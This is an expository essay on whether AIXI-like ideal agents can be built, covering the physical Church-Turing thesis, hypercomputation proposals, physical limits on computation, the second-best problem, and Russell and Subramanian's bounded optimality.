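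This argument doesn't carry over to machines in general. The logician Robin Gandy objected that a machine might change any number of symbols at once. Nor does the argument concern black holes or vibrating membranes, which don't follow rules on paper. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, separate three claims that people make about physics under the same name:

- **Modest:** every function that a physical computing system computes is Turing-computable.
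- **Bold:** a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy.
- **Super-bold:** a universal Turing machine can calculate every physical aspect of any physical system's behaviour.

The bold thesis excludes a physical AIXI with an endless life. If a box displayed AIXI's action after every history, a Turing machine could simulate the box and read the display, so AIXI would be computable, which it is not. The modest thesis also excludes such a box if we agree that the box computes its actions. Random physical events wouldn't help the box much. If a device with a fair coin gives the right answer with a probability above one half, a program can find that answer by working through the possible coin tosses until one answer has more than half of the probability.

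In 1980, Gandy gave the best-known argument for a thesis of this kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains, he assumed that a machine's parts can't be arbitrarily small, that they come in a limited number of types, and that signals have a maximum speed. Only a limited neighbourhood can then affect a part's next state, and there are finitely many kinds of neighbourhood. A Turing machine can therefore look up each part's next state in a finite table, however many parts change at once. Gandy's proof covers discrete, deterministic machines and leaves out analogue ones. Critics have also found discrete machines that don't satisfy his assumptions.

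David Deutsch proposed a physical version of the thesis in 1985, in a founding paper of quantum computing. He noted that a Turing machine can't perfectly simulate a classical system whose state varies continuously, which is why the bold thesis refers to a degree of accuracy. An ordinary computer can simulate Deutsch's quantum computer, though perhaps very slowly, so the quantum computer isn't a counterexample.

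Much of the remaining support for the thesis comes from experience. Computational physicists have simulated many kinds of systems on ordinary computers, and nobody has built a device that computes an incomputable function. *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) reports a suggestion to treat the thesis like the impossibility of perpetual motion, which physicists first inferred from repeated experience and later accepted as a law.

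However, a law of this kind could be false. It is logically possible for a universe to contain a particle that flashes in the nth second if and only if the nth program halts. Its inhabitants could solve the halting problem by timing the flashes, though Turing's analysis of what human clerks can compute would still be correct there. Copeland and Shagrir say they know of no evidence that even the super-bold thesis is false in the actual universe, but they consider it unknown whether any of the three theses is true.

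The super-bold thesis is the most open to challenge. Copeland and Shagrir describe a 2015 proof by Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf about the spectral gap, which is the gap between a material's lowest energy level and the next one. No program can determine, for every description of how a material's particles interact, whether there is a gap. But this doesn't give us a machine for solving the halting problem. A sample of the material might have no gap at any size we test and acquire one at a larger size, and no program can compute the size at which this happens. An experimenter testing ever larger samples, like someone watching a limit computation, would not know whether the latest answer was final.

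### Proposals for computing more than a Turing machine

The most developed proposal for a "hypercomputer", a device that computes something no Turing machine can, uses general relativity. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, known as Malament-Hogarth spacetimes, one traveller's endless future lies entirely in the past of some event in another traveller's life. István Németi and colleagues propose to use a slowly rotating black hole, as Copeland and Shagrir describe:

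1. An ordinary computer stays on Earth and runs the program in question.
2. An observer writes down "never halts" and falls into the black hole.
3. If the program halts, the computer sends a signal, and the observer changes the answer to "halts".
4. Because of the difference in how fast time passes, all of the computer's endless future fits into a finite time for the observer. When that time is up, the answer is correct.

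This would give a near-optimal AIXI what it needs. The computer on Earth could signal each change in its recommended action, and the last signal to arrive would contain the final recommendation.

Németi and colleagues maintain that their machine doesn't conflict with accepted scientific principles, and that a carefully chosen path would let the observer survive. Most objections concern what happens outside the idealised solution. The computer needs unlimited memory and has to keep working forever, although its supply of usable energy may well be finite. Black holes are also expected to evaporate eventually. The effect that squeezes Earth's future into a finite time raises the energy of incoming light without limit, so stray radiation might destroy the observer or the region the scheme needs. An agent would face a further problem, because nothing that falls into a black hole can return to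 the region it left, so the agent would learn the best action where it could no longer take it.

Other proposals use quantities with infinite precision. For example, we can define a number between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't. A rod of exactly that length in metres would encode whether each program halts, and some theoretical neural networks use connection strengths in the same way. But to read the 33rd digit, we would have to measure the rod to within about the width of an atom. By around the 116th digit, we would reach the Planck length of about 10⁻³⁵ metres, below which physicists doubt that length has its usual meaning. We would also need to obtain a rod of the right length, which no algorithm can compute to arbitrary precision.

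Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that even a wave with computable initial conditions can evolve in a way that no Turing machine can calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an open question whether those initial conditions are physically possible.

Gualtiero Piccinini objects to all such schemes on general grounds. *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis* (Piccinini 2011) defends the modest thesis and proposes that a process counts as computing a function only if a finite observer can use it to obtain the values they want. The rod fails because an observer must be able to tell different readings apart, as Piccinini argues in *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation*. *Deflating Hypercomputation* concludes that none of the recent schemes is usable in this sense, but allows that somebody might find one that is.

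This is a good test for an agent, which has to turn its calculations into actions. But the thesis is still empirical under this test, because what a finite observer can build, read and survive depends on the laws of physics. If those laws allowed the flashing particle, a finite observer could easily use it.

### Limits on speed, memory and energy

Suppose the physical Church-Turing thesis is true and we want only a computable approximation to the best policy. Whether a physical system could compute that approximation then depends on how many operations the system can perform.

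Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a quantum system with average energy E above its lowest possible level needs at least a time of h/4E to change into a perfectly distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant. If every operation involves such a change, the maximum rate is

$$\text{operations per second}\le\frac{4E}{h}$$

One joule allows about 6 × 10³³ operations per second. A kilogram of matter would allow about 5 × 10⁵⁰ if all its mass were converted to energy (E = mc²).

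This limit also counts against another kind of hypercomputer, one that takes half a second for its first step, a quarter of a second for the next, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in one second. By the 270th step, it would need more energy than the Sun's entire mass contains.

Memory has a limit too. Jacob Bekenstein argued in 1981 that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can store at most

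$$\text{bits}\le\frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c\ln 2}$$

where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter within a radius of 10 centimetres, this is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. Suppose an agent with ten actions and ten possible percepts per round stores its policy as a table, with an entry for every sequence of percepts. The kilogram has room for at most 42 rounds.

Under Rolf Landauer's 1961 limit, erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The limit applies to operations that destroy information, such as overwriting a memory cell whose old contents are unknown. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run backwards, can in principle avoid most of this heat, but it has to store or undo its intermediate results.

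In 2002, Seth Lloyd applied the speed limit to the whole observable universe and estimated that it can have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, on about 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity can store information too. A rough calculation gives the same number of operations. Light has travelled 13.8 billion light years since the Big Bang. At today's average density, the ordinary matter in a sphere of that radius has an energy of about 3.5 × 10⁶⁸ joules. That energy allows 2 × 10¹⁰² operations per second, or about 10¹²⁰ over the universe's age of about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

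If we include dark matter and dark energy, and use the observable universe's present radius of 46 billion light years, the same calculation gives about 7 × 10¹²². Both versions assume that all the energy goes into computing and that the density was always what it is today.

A more serious objection is that energy alone may not limit how fast a system can compute. Stephen Jordan argued this in 2017, because some theoretical quantum systems compute faster than the speed-limit formula allows. A firm bound would also need limits on how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel. Lloyd's number is therefore better read as an estimate under stated assumptions than as a proven maximum.

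### Looking sixty steps ahead

AIXI's decision rule considers every sequence of actions and percepts up to the end of its life. With ten actions and ten percepts, each step multiplies the number of branches by 100. At a depth of 60 steps, the number of branches is

$$100^{60}=10^{120}$$

An agent that acts once per second and performs one operation per branch would use up Lloyd's budget of operations by looking one minute ahead.

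| Computer | Operations | Deepest full lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer doing 10¹⁸ operations per second for a year | 3 × 10²⁵ | 12 steps |
| One kilogram of matter at the Margolus-Levitin limit for a year | 2 × 10⁵⁸ | 29 steps |
| All the ordinary matter in Lloyd's calculation, erasing one bit per branch at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero | 10⁹¹ | 45 steps |
| Observable universe so far, Lloyd's estimate | 10¹²⁰ | 60 steps |
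| Observable universe so far, with the larger radius and all forms of energy | 7 × 10¹²² | 61 steps |

The uncertainty in Lloyd's figure hardly matters, because a computer 100 times as powerful could look only one step further ahead. Even a quantum computer that needed only the square root of the number of operations would at most double the number of steps it could look ahead.

The table also shows that a policy can be computable and still be impractical to compute. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each round counts 10% less than the one before, an agent that knows its environment can come within 0.01 of the best value by looking only 51 rounds ahead. An exhaustive search to that depth would have to examine 10¹⁰² branches. If the discount is 1% per round, the agent has to look 528 rounds ahead, and the search grows to 10¹⁰⁵⁶ branches.

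These are the computing requirements of one method, and many problems can be solved with much less computation. In a Markov decision process with 1,000 states, it doesn't matter how the agent reached its current state, so the agent can work backwards and calculate one value per state and step. With ten actions and ten possible next states for each, planning 60 steps ahead takes about six million operations. AIXI has no such shortcut in general, because its hypothesis class includes environments where the reward depends on the whole history. It would also have to calculate the probability of each branch under its prior, which no program can do exactly.

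The proof that AIXI is not Turing-computable would hold under any physical laws, but the further conclusion that nobody could build AIXI requires something like the bold thesis, which is a claim about physics. The limits on speed, memory and energy are more obviously contingent, since they depend on the values of physical constants and the age and contents of the universe. But the number of branches grows at the same rate whatever the physics, so more generous physics would help little. A universe that could perform a million times as many operations as ours would let the agent look only three steps further ahead.

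## What does an unbuildable optimum say about buildable agents?

The optimality theorems for AIXI imply that no machine we build can beat it, though this depends on how we measure performance. They don't imply that machines get better as they come to resemble AIXI, or that engineers should try to copy it.

### An upper limit on performance

Let B be the set of policies that buildable agents can follow, and Π the set of competitors in the theorem. If B is a subset of Π and the same score J applies to both, then

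$$\sup_{\pi\in B}J(\pi)\;\le\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}J(\pi)$$

The left side is the supremum of the buildable agents' scores, the lowest number that none of them exceeds. The inequality holds because adding more agents to the set can't lower the supremum.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use AIXI as an upper limit of this kind. They base their account of intelligence on the Legg-Hutter score, which is essentially an agent's average value under AIXI's prior. AIXI therefore has the highest possible score, and they place it at the end of a scale that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence. They also say its prediction method is the most data-efficient, because it makes the fewest errors on average over all computable environments.

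The limit applies to the average across environments, not to each environment. In the button game, always pressing right earns 1.60 on the generous machine, while the policy with the best average earns 1.54 there. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point about driving. Google's self-driving car would drive better than AIXI because it starts with a lot of knowledge about roads on Earth, but it would do worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

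Genewein and colleagues consider such comparisons unfair unless AIXI starts with the same training data, since AIXI is a learning algorithm and the car has already been trained. They accept that even then a specialised algorithm might win on a particular set of benchmarks, but add that AIXI is guaranteed to win eventually as the benchmarks broaden towards all computable tasks. However, we can't tell from this guarantee how broad the benchmarks have to be. Suppose a specialised agent scores 0.3 more than AIXI on tasks that carry half the total weight. The theorem then implies that AIXI scores at least 0.3 more on average on the other half, but those may be tasks nobody cares about.

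The inequality also applies to buildable agents only if they are among the policies the theorem compares. A slow agent can be included if we divide time into short rounds and count "do nothing yet" as an action, since it is then a policy that often does nothing. But if the reward also depends on how much electricity the agent's processor uses, two machines could take the same actions and get different rewards. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it gives each policy a single value in each environment.

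### Why the limit doesn't rank agents

Suppose AIXI scores 0.9 and two buildable agents score 0.3 and 0.6. The theorem implies that neither agent can exceed 0.9, but that would still be true if their scores were swapped. To rank the agents, we need to know or estimate their scores.

The ranking can also depend on the reference machine. Hibbard proved in 2009 that, for any computable environment μ and any small number ε, there is a reference machine that gives every agent π a Legg-Hutter score in this range:

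$$\tfrac12 V_\mu^\pi\;\le\;V^\pi\;<\;\tfrac12 V_\mu^\pi+\varepsilon$$

Suppose agent A earns 0.9 at chess and 0.2 at driving, while agent B earns 0.2 at chess and 0.9 at driving. With ε = 0.01, one reference machine gives A a score of about 0.45 and B about 0.10, and another reverses the scores. Each reference machine has its own version of AIXI, which scores at least as high as both agents by that machine's measure. The optimality theorem therefore holds for both machines and doesn't help us choose between A and B.

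### The theory of the second best

If we can't build the ideal agent, copying as many of its features as we can may not give us the best agent we can build. In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed how a similar approach can fail in economics. They considered an economy that is efficient if it meets a list of conditions, such as every firm's price being equal to its marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit). They proved that if one of these conditions can't be met, it is generally no longer best to meet the others, even where that is still possible.

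The encyclopedia entry *Theory of Second Best* uses the example of a monopoly that charges more than its marginal cost. Suppose this monopoly sells steel. If aluminium producers sell at cost, builders will use too much aluminium and too little steel, so a higher aluminium price could make the economy more efficient.

Wiens (2019) points out in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* that the mathematics also applies outside economics. We can use it in any situation where value depends continuously on several variables that trade off against each other.

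The following game has a similar structure to the theorem, but it isn't an exact instance because its variables aren't all continuous. An agent chooses one of nine boxes. Each box is equally likely to be worth any amount between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The ideal agent checks all nine boxes instantly and takes the best one, which is worth 0.9 on average. A buildable agent needs one second to check each box, and each second reduces its reward by 0.05.

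| Agent | Average contents | Average loss from delay | Score | Chooses the same box as the ideal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: checks all nine instantly | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 100% |
| Checks all nine, takes the best | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 100% |
| Checks eight, takes the best | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 89% |
| Checks four, takes the best | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 44% |
| Takes a box without checking | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 11% |
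| Stops at the first box worth at least 0.7, or takes the best if there is none | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 48% |

The agent that checks all nine boxes always reaches the ideal decision eventually, a property called calculative rationality. But both it and the truncated copy that checks eight boxes answer so late that taking a box at random would be better.

The stopping rule scores 0.68, and no truncated copy scores above 0.60. Once an agent has found a box worth 0.7, checking another would raise the value of its best box by only 0.045 on average, which is less than the 0.05 it loses from the delay. The ideal agent doesn't need a stopping rule, so we wouldn't discover this one by studying what the ideal agent does.

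Some features of the ideal are still worth copying. For example, an agent that has checked several boxes and decided to stop should usually take the best one it has found. Schwarz warns in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that the second-best theorem doesn't show we should generally stay away from an ideal. The theorem concerns the ratios at which variables trade off, and it doesn't apply if the variables are separable, which roughly means that the value of each doesn't depend on the others.

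Schwarz also suggests that if we describe outcomes in terms of basic goods, where more is always better, the best achievable outcome may always be the one closest to the ideal. In the box game, the basic goods are valuable contents and a quick answer. But if we measure closeness by how much value an agent loses compared with the ideal, the closest agent is the one with the highest score, and knowing that doesn't tell us how to build it.

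One could still defend copying the ideal because we often know too little to work out the second-best solution. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that in such cases it is best, under quite general conditions, to meet the ideal conditions one at a time wherever possible. Lipsey disagrees in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), because the effect of a single change depends on its context. The box game supports Lipsey, since checking one more box helps an agent that would otherwise check two but harms one that would otherwise check four.

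### Classes with no best member

There may be no best buildable agent, although we have assumed so far that there is one. Suppose agent n uses n bits of memory and earns 1 − 1/n. Agent 10 earns 0.9, agent 100 earns 0.99, and each agent earns less than the next. The supremum is 1, but no agent attains it. If agents can use at most N bits, agent N is the best.

The same problem can arise for policies even when computation is unlimited. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an environment that gives a reward only once, when the agent first takes a certain action. The reward is 1 − 1/t if the agent takes that action in round t. Without discounting, waiting another round is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

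A finite set of agents always has a best member. An infinite set of policies has one if it is compact and the utility function is continuous, and Wyeth and Hutter use this to show that optimal policies exist for a version of AIXI with a general utility function. Continuity means, roughly, that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to the total utility. The proof idea is as follows:

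1. Take an endless list of policies whose values approach the supremum.
2. There are finitely many actions, so infinitely many of these policies agree on the first action. Among those, infinitely many also agree on what to do after each possible first percept, and so on.
3. Combine these agreed choices into a single policy. For any number of rounds, it matches policies arbitrarily far down the list.
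4. By continuity, later rounds hardly matter, so the combined policy attains the supremum.

In the waiting game, the list could be "act in round 1", "act in round 2", and so on. The combined policy is to wait forever, which has a value of 0 rather than 1 because the utility function isn't continuous. If each round counts 10% less than the one before, the problem disappears, and the optimal policy is to act in round 4, which has a value of about 0.55.

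The set of all policies is compact, but the set of computable policies isn't, because a sequence of computable policies can converge to an incomputable one, such as AIXI. Suppose each round counts 10% less than the one before, and the weights add up to 1. A computable agent could store AIXI's actions for the first m rounds in a table and do anything afterwards. Its average score under AIXI's prior would be within 0.9ᵐ of AIXI's, so computable agents can come as close to AIXI's score as we like.

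However, no computable agent can equal AIXI's score, since it would then be following an optimal policy, and Leike and Hutter's argument shows that no optimal policy is computable. So there is no best computable agent by AIXI's measure. Whichever one we choose, another does better, for example by storing a longer table.

A further difficulty is that some computable problems have no fastest program, as Manuel Blum proved in 1967. For any program that solves such a problem, another one is faster on all but finitely many inputs. The faster program can take k steps where the first takes 2ᵏ. Hutter (2002) notes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that these ever-faster programs also get longer, and that no algorithm can generate the whole sequence.

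Blum's theorem could rule out a best agent if the agent had to solve ever larger cases of such a problem and its reward depended on speed. The theorem matters much less for an agent with a fixed lifetime and memory. Such an agent receives only finitely many inputs, all of which might be exceptions to the speedup, and only finitely many programs can fit in its memory.

Hutter shows that a nearly fastest program exists if we compare only programs that provably solve the problem and have a provable limit on their running time. The program spends 10% of its time searching through proofs for such competitors, 10% calculating their time limits for the current input, and 80% running whichever program has the lowest limit so far. For any competitor p with time limit t, its running time on input x is at most

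$$5\,t(x)+d\cdot(\text{time to calculate }t(x))+c$$

where d and c don't depend on x. For example, if there is a provably correct way to multiply n × n matrices in about n² log n steps, Hutter's program will take at most about five times as long on large enough matrices, even though nobody has told it the method. But the bound on c grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, it is more than 10³⁰² steps, compared with Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations for the observable universe.

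### Finding the best agent

An excellent agent may be physically possible even if nobody could find it. Under Bekenstein's limit, as noted earlier, a kilogram of matter could store a complete policy for 42 rounds. If it stored the right policy, and each round counted 10% less than the one before, the agent would come within 0.012 of AIXI's score. With a discount of 1% per round, we could only be sure that it came within 0.66. The limit on memory therefore doesn't rule out a near-match for AIXI, at least when later rounds are heavily discounted, but someone would have to know which policy to store.

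Finding the best program is sometimes impossible even when one exists. There are finitely many programs of at most N bits, so at least one of those that compute a policy has the highest score under AIXI's prior. But no program can return one of these best programs for every N. If one could, we could write a short program that uses it to find the best program of at most 2ᴺ bits and then runs the result. For large N, this short program has fewer than N bits, so some program of at most N bits does as well as the best one of at most 2ᴺ bits. By repeating the argument, we find that beyond some length, longer programs never do better. This is false, because for every computable agent there is a better one.

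That proof puts no limit on how long the programs may run. If we instead give each program a fixed time limit and a finite set of tests, we can find the best one by trying them all. But there are about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ strings of 400 bits, the length of 50 characters of text. Even one operation per string would exceed Lloyd's total for the universe.

Making the ideal finite doesn't remove this problem. Hibbard argues that an agent in our universe doesn't need hypotheses with unlimited memory, since the observable universe can hold only finitely many bits. Hibbard's agent considers only programs with a fixed memory limit and looks for the one that best combines shortness with fit to the agent's history.

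This search always ends. One candidate program lists everything the agent has observed, and no program longer than that one can beat it, because the prior would penalize the extra length too heavily. However, if the listing program has 1,000 bits, an exhaustive search could involve up to about 10³⁰¹ programs.

None of this means that good agents are hard to find. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in nearly all realistic domains, including chess, and that progress comes from making search more efficient, for example with heuristics and learned estimates of how good a position is. These methods find programs that work well, usually without proof that no better one exists.

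### What an ideal agent is useful for

Genewein and colleagues compare the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't immediately lead to a design for a modern combustion engine. Engineers can still use thermodynamics to rule out impossible designs. An engine that runs between 800 and 300 kelvin can't turn more than 62.5% of its heat into work, so an inventor who promises 70% must be wrong. But an ideal engine that reaches this limit would have to run infinitely slowly and deliver no power, so it would be useless in a car.

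The comparison with engines overstates AIXI's usefulness as a benchmark in one respect. We can calculate an engine's maximum efficiency from two temperatures, but AIXI's score is incomputable. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for suitable utility functions, a program can produce increasing lower bounds on the best possible score. Those bounds alone don't show how far a given agent is from the limit, because the next bound might always be higher.

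Genewein and colleagues also think the theory gives some support to current methods of building AI. Training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as approximating AIXI's universal predictor with limited resources, and adding planning and search would bring the system closer to AIXI's design. From this they infer that the current approach might reach superintelligence without hitting a fundamental theoretical barrier, but they call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". They also accept that modern AI has mostly developed without help from the theory, and they list several shortcomings in it, including that AIXI isn't in its own hypothesis class.

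The blogger nostalgebraist (2018), in *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, doubts that such ideals can explain why practical methods work. Many of them have the form "search through all practical strategies and follow the best ones", which is not a practical strategy. Any agent we can build follows just one practical strategy. If averaging over several models is a good idea and a computer can do it, some practical strategy already does it, and the ideal only shows what we would gain from doing more than any computer can. A strong chess player may choose the same moves as someone who consults every chess player in the world and weights their advice by past results, without even approximately following that procedure.

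In the online discussion of *Embedded World-Models*, a reader replied that approximating an ideal often works well in chess. The ideal program searches every line of play to the end, which takes far too long. Searching a few moves ahead and estimating the value of the resulting positions is a good practical method.

In response, nostalgebraist pointed out that we can approach the same ideal in many ways, and compared them to different series for π. The first ten terms of 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − … give π with an error of about 0.1. With ten terms for each series in John Machin's 1706 formula, the error is less than 10⁻¹⁴. Both methods truncate an exact sum for π, so truncation can't explain why one is so much more accurate. Similarly, checking four boxes and checking eight in the box game both truncate the ideal agent's search. So the success of chess programs is evidence for a particular way of cutting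 the search short, not for truncating ideals in general.

Another reader's more modest defence seems right. An exact account of the ideal is useful as a record of what the engineers left out, whether or not the finished system resembles it. For example, working out how a depth camera is moving is very hard in general, but much easier if we assume that one image differs from the next mainly by a simple geometric transformation. If the system later fails, we know which assumption to check first.

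Demski and Garrabrant object to more than the computation AIXI would require. They accept that AIXI can teach us about real agents to the extent that those agents approximately update their probabilities over a good enough set of hypotheses. But they argue that an agent inside the world also has to solve problems that are "different in kind".

One example is what they call logical uncertainty. An agent might know the exact laws of physics and initial state of its universe and still be unable to work out most of what follows from them. It needs a way to assign probabilities to consequences it hasn't calculated, and to decide which ones are worth calculating. AIXI already knows everything that follows from its hypotheses, so it has no method for this that a smaller agent could approximate, just as the ideal agent in the box game has no stopping rule.

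## What is the best program for a given machine?

In the box game, the best buildable agent used a stopping rule that we wouldn't find by studying the ideal agent. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian proposed looking for such agents directly. They fix a machine and ask which of the programs it can run scores highest. A program that computes slowly loses score whenever delay matters.

### From ideal actions to ideal programs

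Russell and Subramanian distinguish four standards of rationality, which we can compare for a chess computer in a tournament.

A perfectly rational computer would always play the move with the highest expected score, without needing any time to find it. A calculatively rational one, like the agent that checks all nine boxes, eventually finds that move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

Metalevel rationality takes into account the time spent thinking. Before every move, the computer must choose the best combination of calculations and move that fits the time limit. If examining five particular positions would lead it to the strongest move, it should examine those five. But working out which five they are is often harder than the chess problem itself, and this standard doesn't count the time spent working that out.

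Bounded optimality compares whole programs. A program's score reflects all the time it uses, including the time it spends choosing which calculations to run. Russell and Subramanian prefer this standard because a designer controls only the program, which then generates both the calculations and the actions.

To make this precise, they describe the machine, or "architecture", M as a fixed interpreter. At each time step, M takes the program l, its internal state I and the latest percept O, executes a finite number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action A:

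$$M:\;(l,\,I_t,\,O_t)\;\mapsto\;(I_{t+1},\,A_t)$$

The action can be to do nothing, which is what happens while a program is still calculating. Every program l therefore produces some agent function, written Agent(l, M), even if the agent spends most of its life idle. This gives a formal definition of the feasible agent functions:

$$\text{Feasible}(M)=\{f: f=\text{Agent}(l,M)\text{ for some }l\in\mathcal L_M\}$$

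Here $\mathcal L_M$ is the set of programs that M can run. Some computable tasks aren't feasible, such as announcing whether a number is prime one step after seeing it. A program with enough time can test numbers of any length. But if M executes only a thousand instructions per step, no program on M can read all of a sufficiently long number before the answer is due.

In this notation, a bounded-optimal program is

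$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal L_M}\;\sum_E p(E)\,V(l,M,E)$$

V is the utility of what happens when M runs l in environment E, and p(E) is the probability of that environment. The utility function belongs to the designer, and the program doesn't have to represent it.

Suppose a personal computer has eight megabytes of program memory, or 2²⁶ bits. It can hold any one of 2 to the power of 2²⁶ programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them don't play legal chess. But at least one has the highest expected score against a given population of grandmasters under tournament rules, though Russell and Subramanian don't identify it.

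### Three rules and an unknown deadline

Russell and Subramanian can find a provably best program for a much simpler kind of machine. A program on this machine is a list of decision rules to run in order. Each rule takes a certain time and recommends an action, and a rule's quality is the expected reward from that action. When the deadline arrives, the machine follows the best rule it has completed.

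Their example has a quick rule with quality 0.2 that takes 2 seconds, a medium rule with quality 0.5 that takes 5 seconds, and a slow rule with quality 0.7 that takes 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds.

To find a program's value, we multiply each improvement in quality by the probability that the deadline comes after it, and add the results. If the machine runs the quick rule and then the medium rule, it has an answer of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and one of quality 0.5 after 7 seconds. The value is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.25.

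| Program | Rules finish after | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 s | 0.16 |
| Medium | 5 s | 0.25 |
| Slow | 7 s | 0.21 |
| Quick, medium | 2 s, 7 s | 0.25 |
| Quick, slow | 2 s, 9 s | 0.21 |
| Medium, slow | 5 s, 12 s | 0.25 |
| Quick, medium, slow | 2 s, 7 s, 14 s | 0.25 |

Russell and Subramanian correctly give "quick, medium" as a bounded-optimal program, but the table shows that three others tie with it, including the medium rule on its own. Adding the slow rule after the medium one makes no difference because the slow rule would finish after the last possible deadline. Putting the quick rule first provides an answer of quality 0.2 during the 5 seconds in which the medium rule runs, but delays the medium rule's answer of quality 0.5 by 2 seconds. These effects cancel exactly. If we also allow programs that run a better rule before a worse one, seven of the fifteen possible programs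 tie.

The tie depends on the numbers. If the quick rule had quality 0.3, running it before the medium rule would be worth 0.30, while no single rule would be worth more than 0.25. The best program also depends on the kind of time pressure. If the deadline is known to be 6 seconds, the medium rule alone is best. If there is no deadline but each second of running time lowers the value by 0.05, the slow rule is best, with a value of 0.35.

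With more rules, we need a better method than listing programs. Russell and Subramanian prove that some optimal program runs its rules in order of increasing quality, but that still leaves about a trillion programs for 40 rules. The best program that finishes with a given rule at a given time must extend the best program that finishes with some lower-quality rule just as the given rule starts. A computer can therefore fill in a table of these partial solutions. If the 40 rules take 1 to 40 seconds each, this requires roughly 1.3 million steps.

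They tested the method on a simulated mail sorter. Each rule is a neural network that reads postcodes, and the deadline is the arrival of the next letter. At the best sorting speed, about six letters per minute, the optimal sequence of networks achieved about 7% more utility than the best single network on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular.

The proof covers only programs that run the supplied rules in sequence. A program that worked differently might do better on the same processor, but this machine's language doesn't include it.

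The designer also has to know the quality of each rule, but Russell and Subramanian prove that approximate knowledge is enough for an approximately optimal program. Suppose a learning algorithm finds a rule within 0.02 of the best one for each running time, and estimates the quality of each rule to within 0.01. The resulting program is at most 0.04 worse than the best program, with a probability that depends on how reliable the learning was. The estimation error counts twice because the designer may overestimate the chosen program and underestimate the best one. The learning algorithm runs outside the agent, so the agent's score doesn't include the work of learning.

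### Optimal up to a faster machine

It is usually too hard to find the single best program for a realistic machine. Computer scientists have the same problem with ordinary algorithms, and they usually settle for one whose running time is within a constant factor of the best possible. Asymptotic bounded optimality (ABO) extends this idea to agents. Let V* be a program's lowest value in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be the machine M made k times faster. A program l is ABO if there are constants k and n₀ such that

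$$V^*(l,kM,n)\ge V^*(l',M,n)\quad\text{for every program }l'\text{ and every }n>n_0$$

The same k has to work against every rival. One version gives kM k times as much memory, and another uses average values. Many agents decide for themselves how long to think, so it is unclear what running one "k times longer" would mean. Russell and Subramanian therefore speed up the machine instead of giving the program more time.

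If the fastest method for sorting a list of n items needs n log₂ n steps, a program that needs five times as many is ABO with k = 5. A program that needs n² steps is not ABO, because no fixed speed-up is enough for every list length. To match the fastest method, it would need a machine about 50,000 times faster for a list of a million items and about 33 million times faster for a billion.

Russell and Subramanian show that the classical notion of an optimal algorithm is a special case of asymptotic bounded optimality (ABO). Suppose a wrong answer earns nothing, and the reward for a correct answer depends only on the running time and falls as that time increases. Running a program on a machine k times faster divides its running time by k. Its worst-case reward on the faster machine is therefore at least as high as a rival's on the original machine exactly when its worst-case running time on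 the original machine is at most k times the rival's, which is the classical condition.

ABO also makes it possible to write one program for many kinds of time pressure. Russell and Subramanian build a "universal" program that runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more seconds, one after another. With the three rules above, the universal program does nothing at first, then runs the quick rule twice, and then runs the slow rule.

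On the original machine, the slow rule would finish only after 11 seconds, so the universal program is worth 0.16. On a machine four times as fast, the quick rule finishes after half a second and the slow rule after 2.75 seconds. At every moment, the universal program's answer is then at least as good as any program's answer on the original machine. With the deadline somewhere in the next 10 seconds, its value is about 0.55. It still isn't the best program for the faster machine, because running the slow rule alone there is worth about 0.58.

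The factor of four comes from the doubling. Runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds take 15 seconds in total. If an interruption comes just before the end, the longest completed run lasted only 4 seconds, slightly more than a quarter of the time used. With further doublings, the ratio of the time used to the longest completed run approaches four. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) notes that no other schedule of this kind has a better worst-case ratio. If the component programs are only ABO, the factor is four times the largest of their constants.

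The universal program also needs a stopping condition. If a signal marks the deadline, the program can return its current answer. If there is only a penalty for each second, nothing in the program indicates when further computation stops being worthwhile, so the designer has to supply a target quality that suits the penalty.

### Searching through all programs

The universal program needs someone to supply a good program for each deadline. Leonid Levin showed in 1973 how to avoid this for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives each l-bit program a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the available time. It checks every output and stops at the first correct one.

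If a program p solves the problem in time T, including the check, then Levin search needs at most

$$2^{\ell(p)}\,T$$

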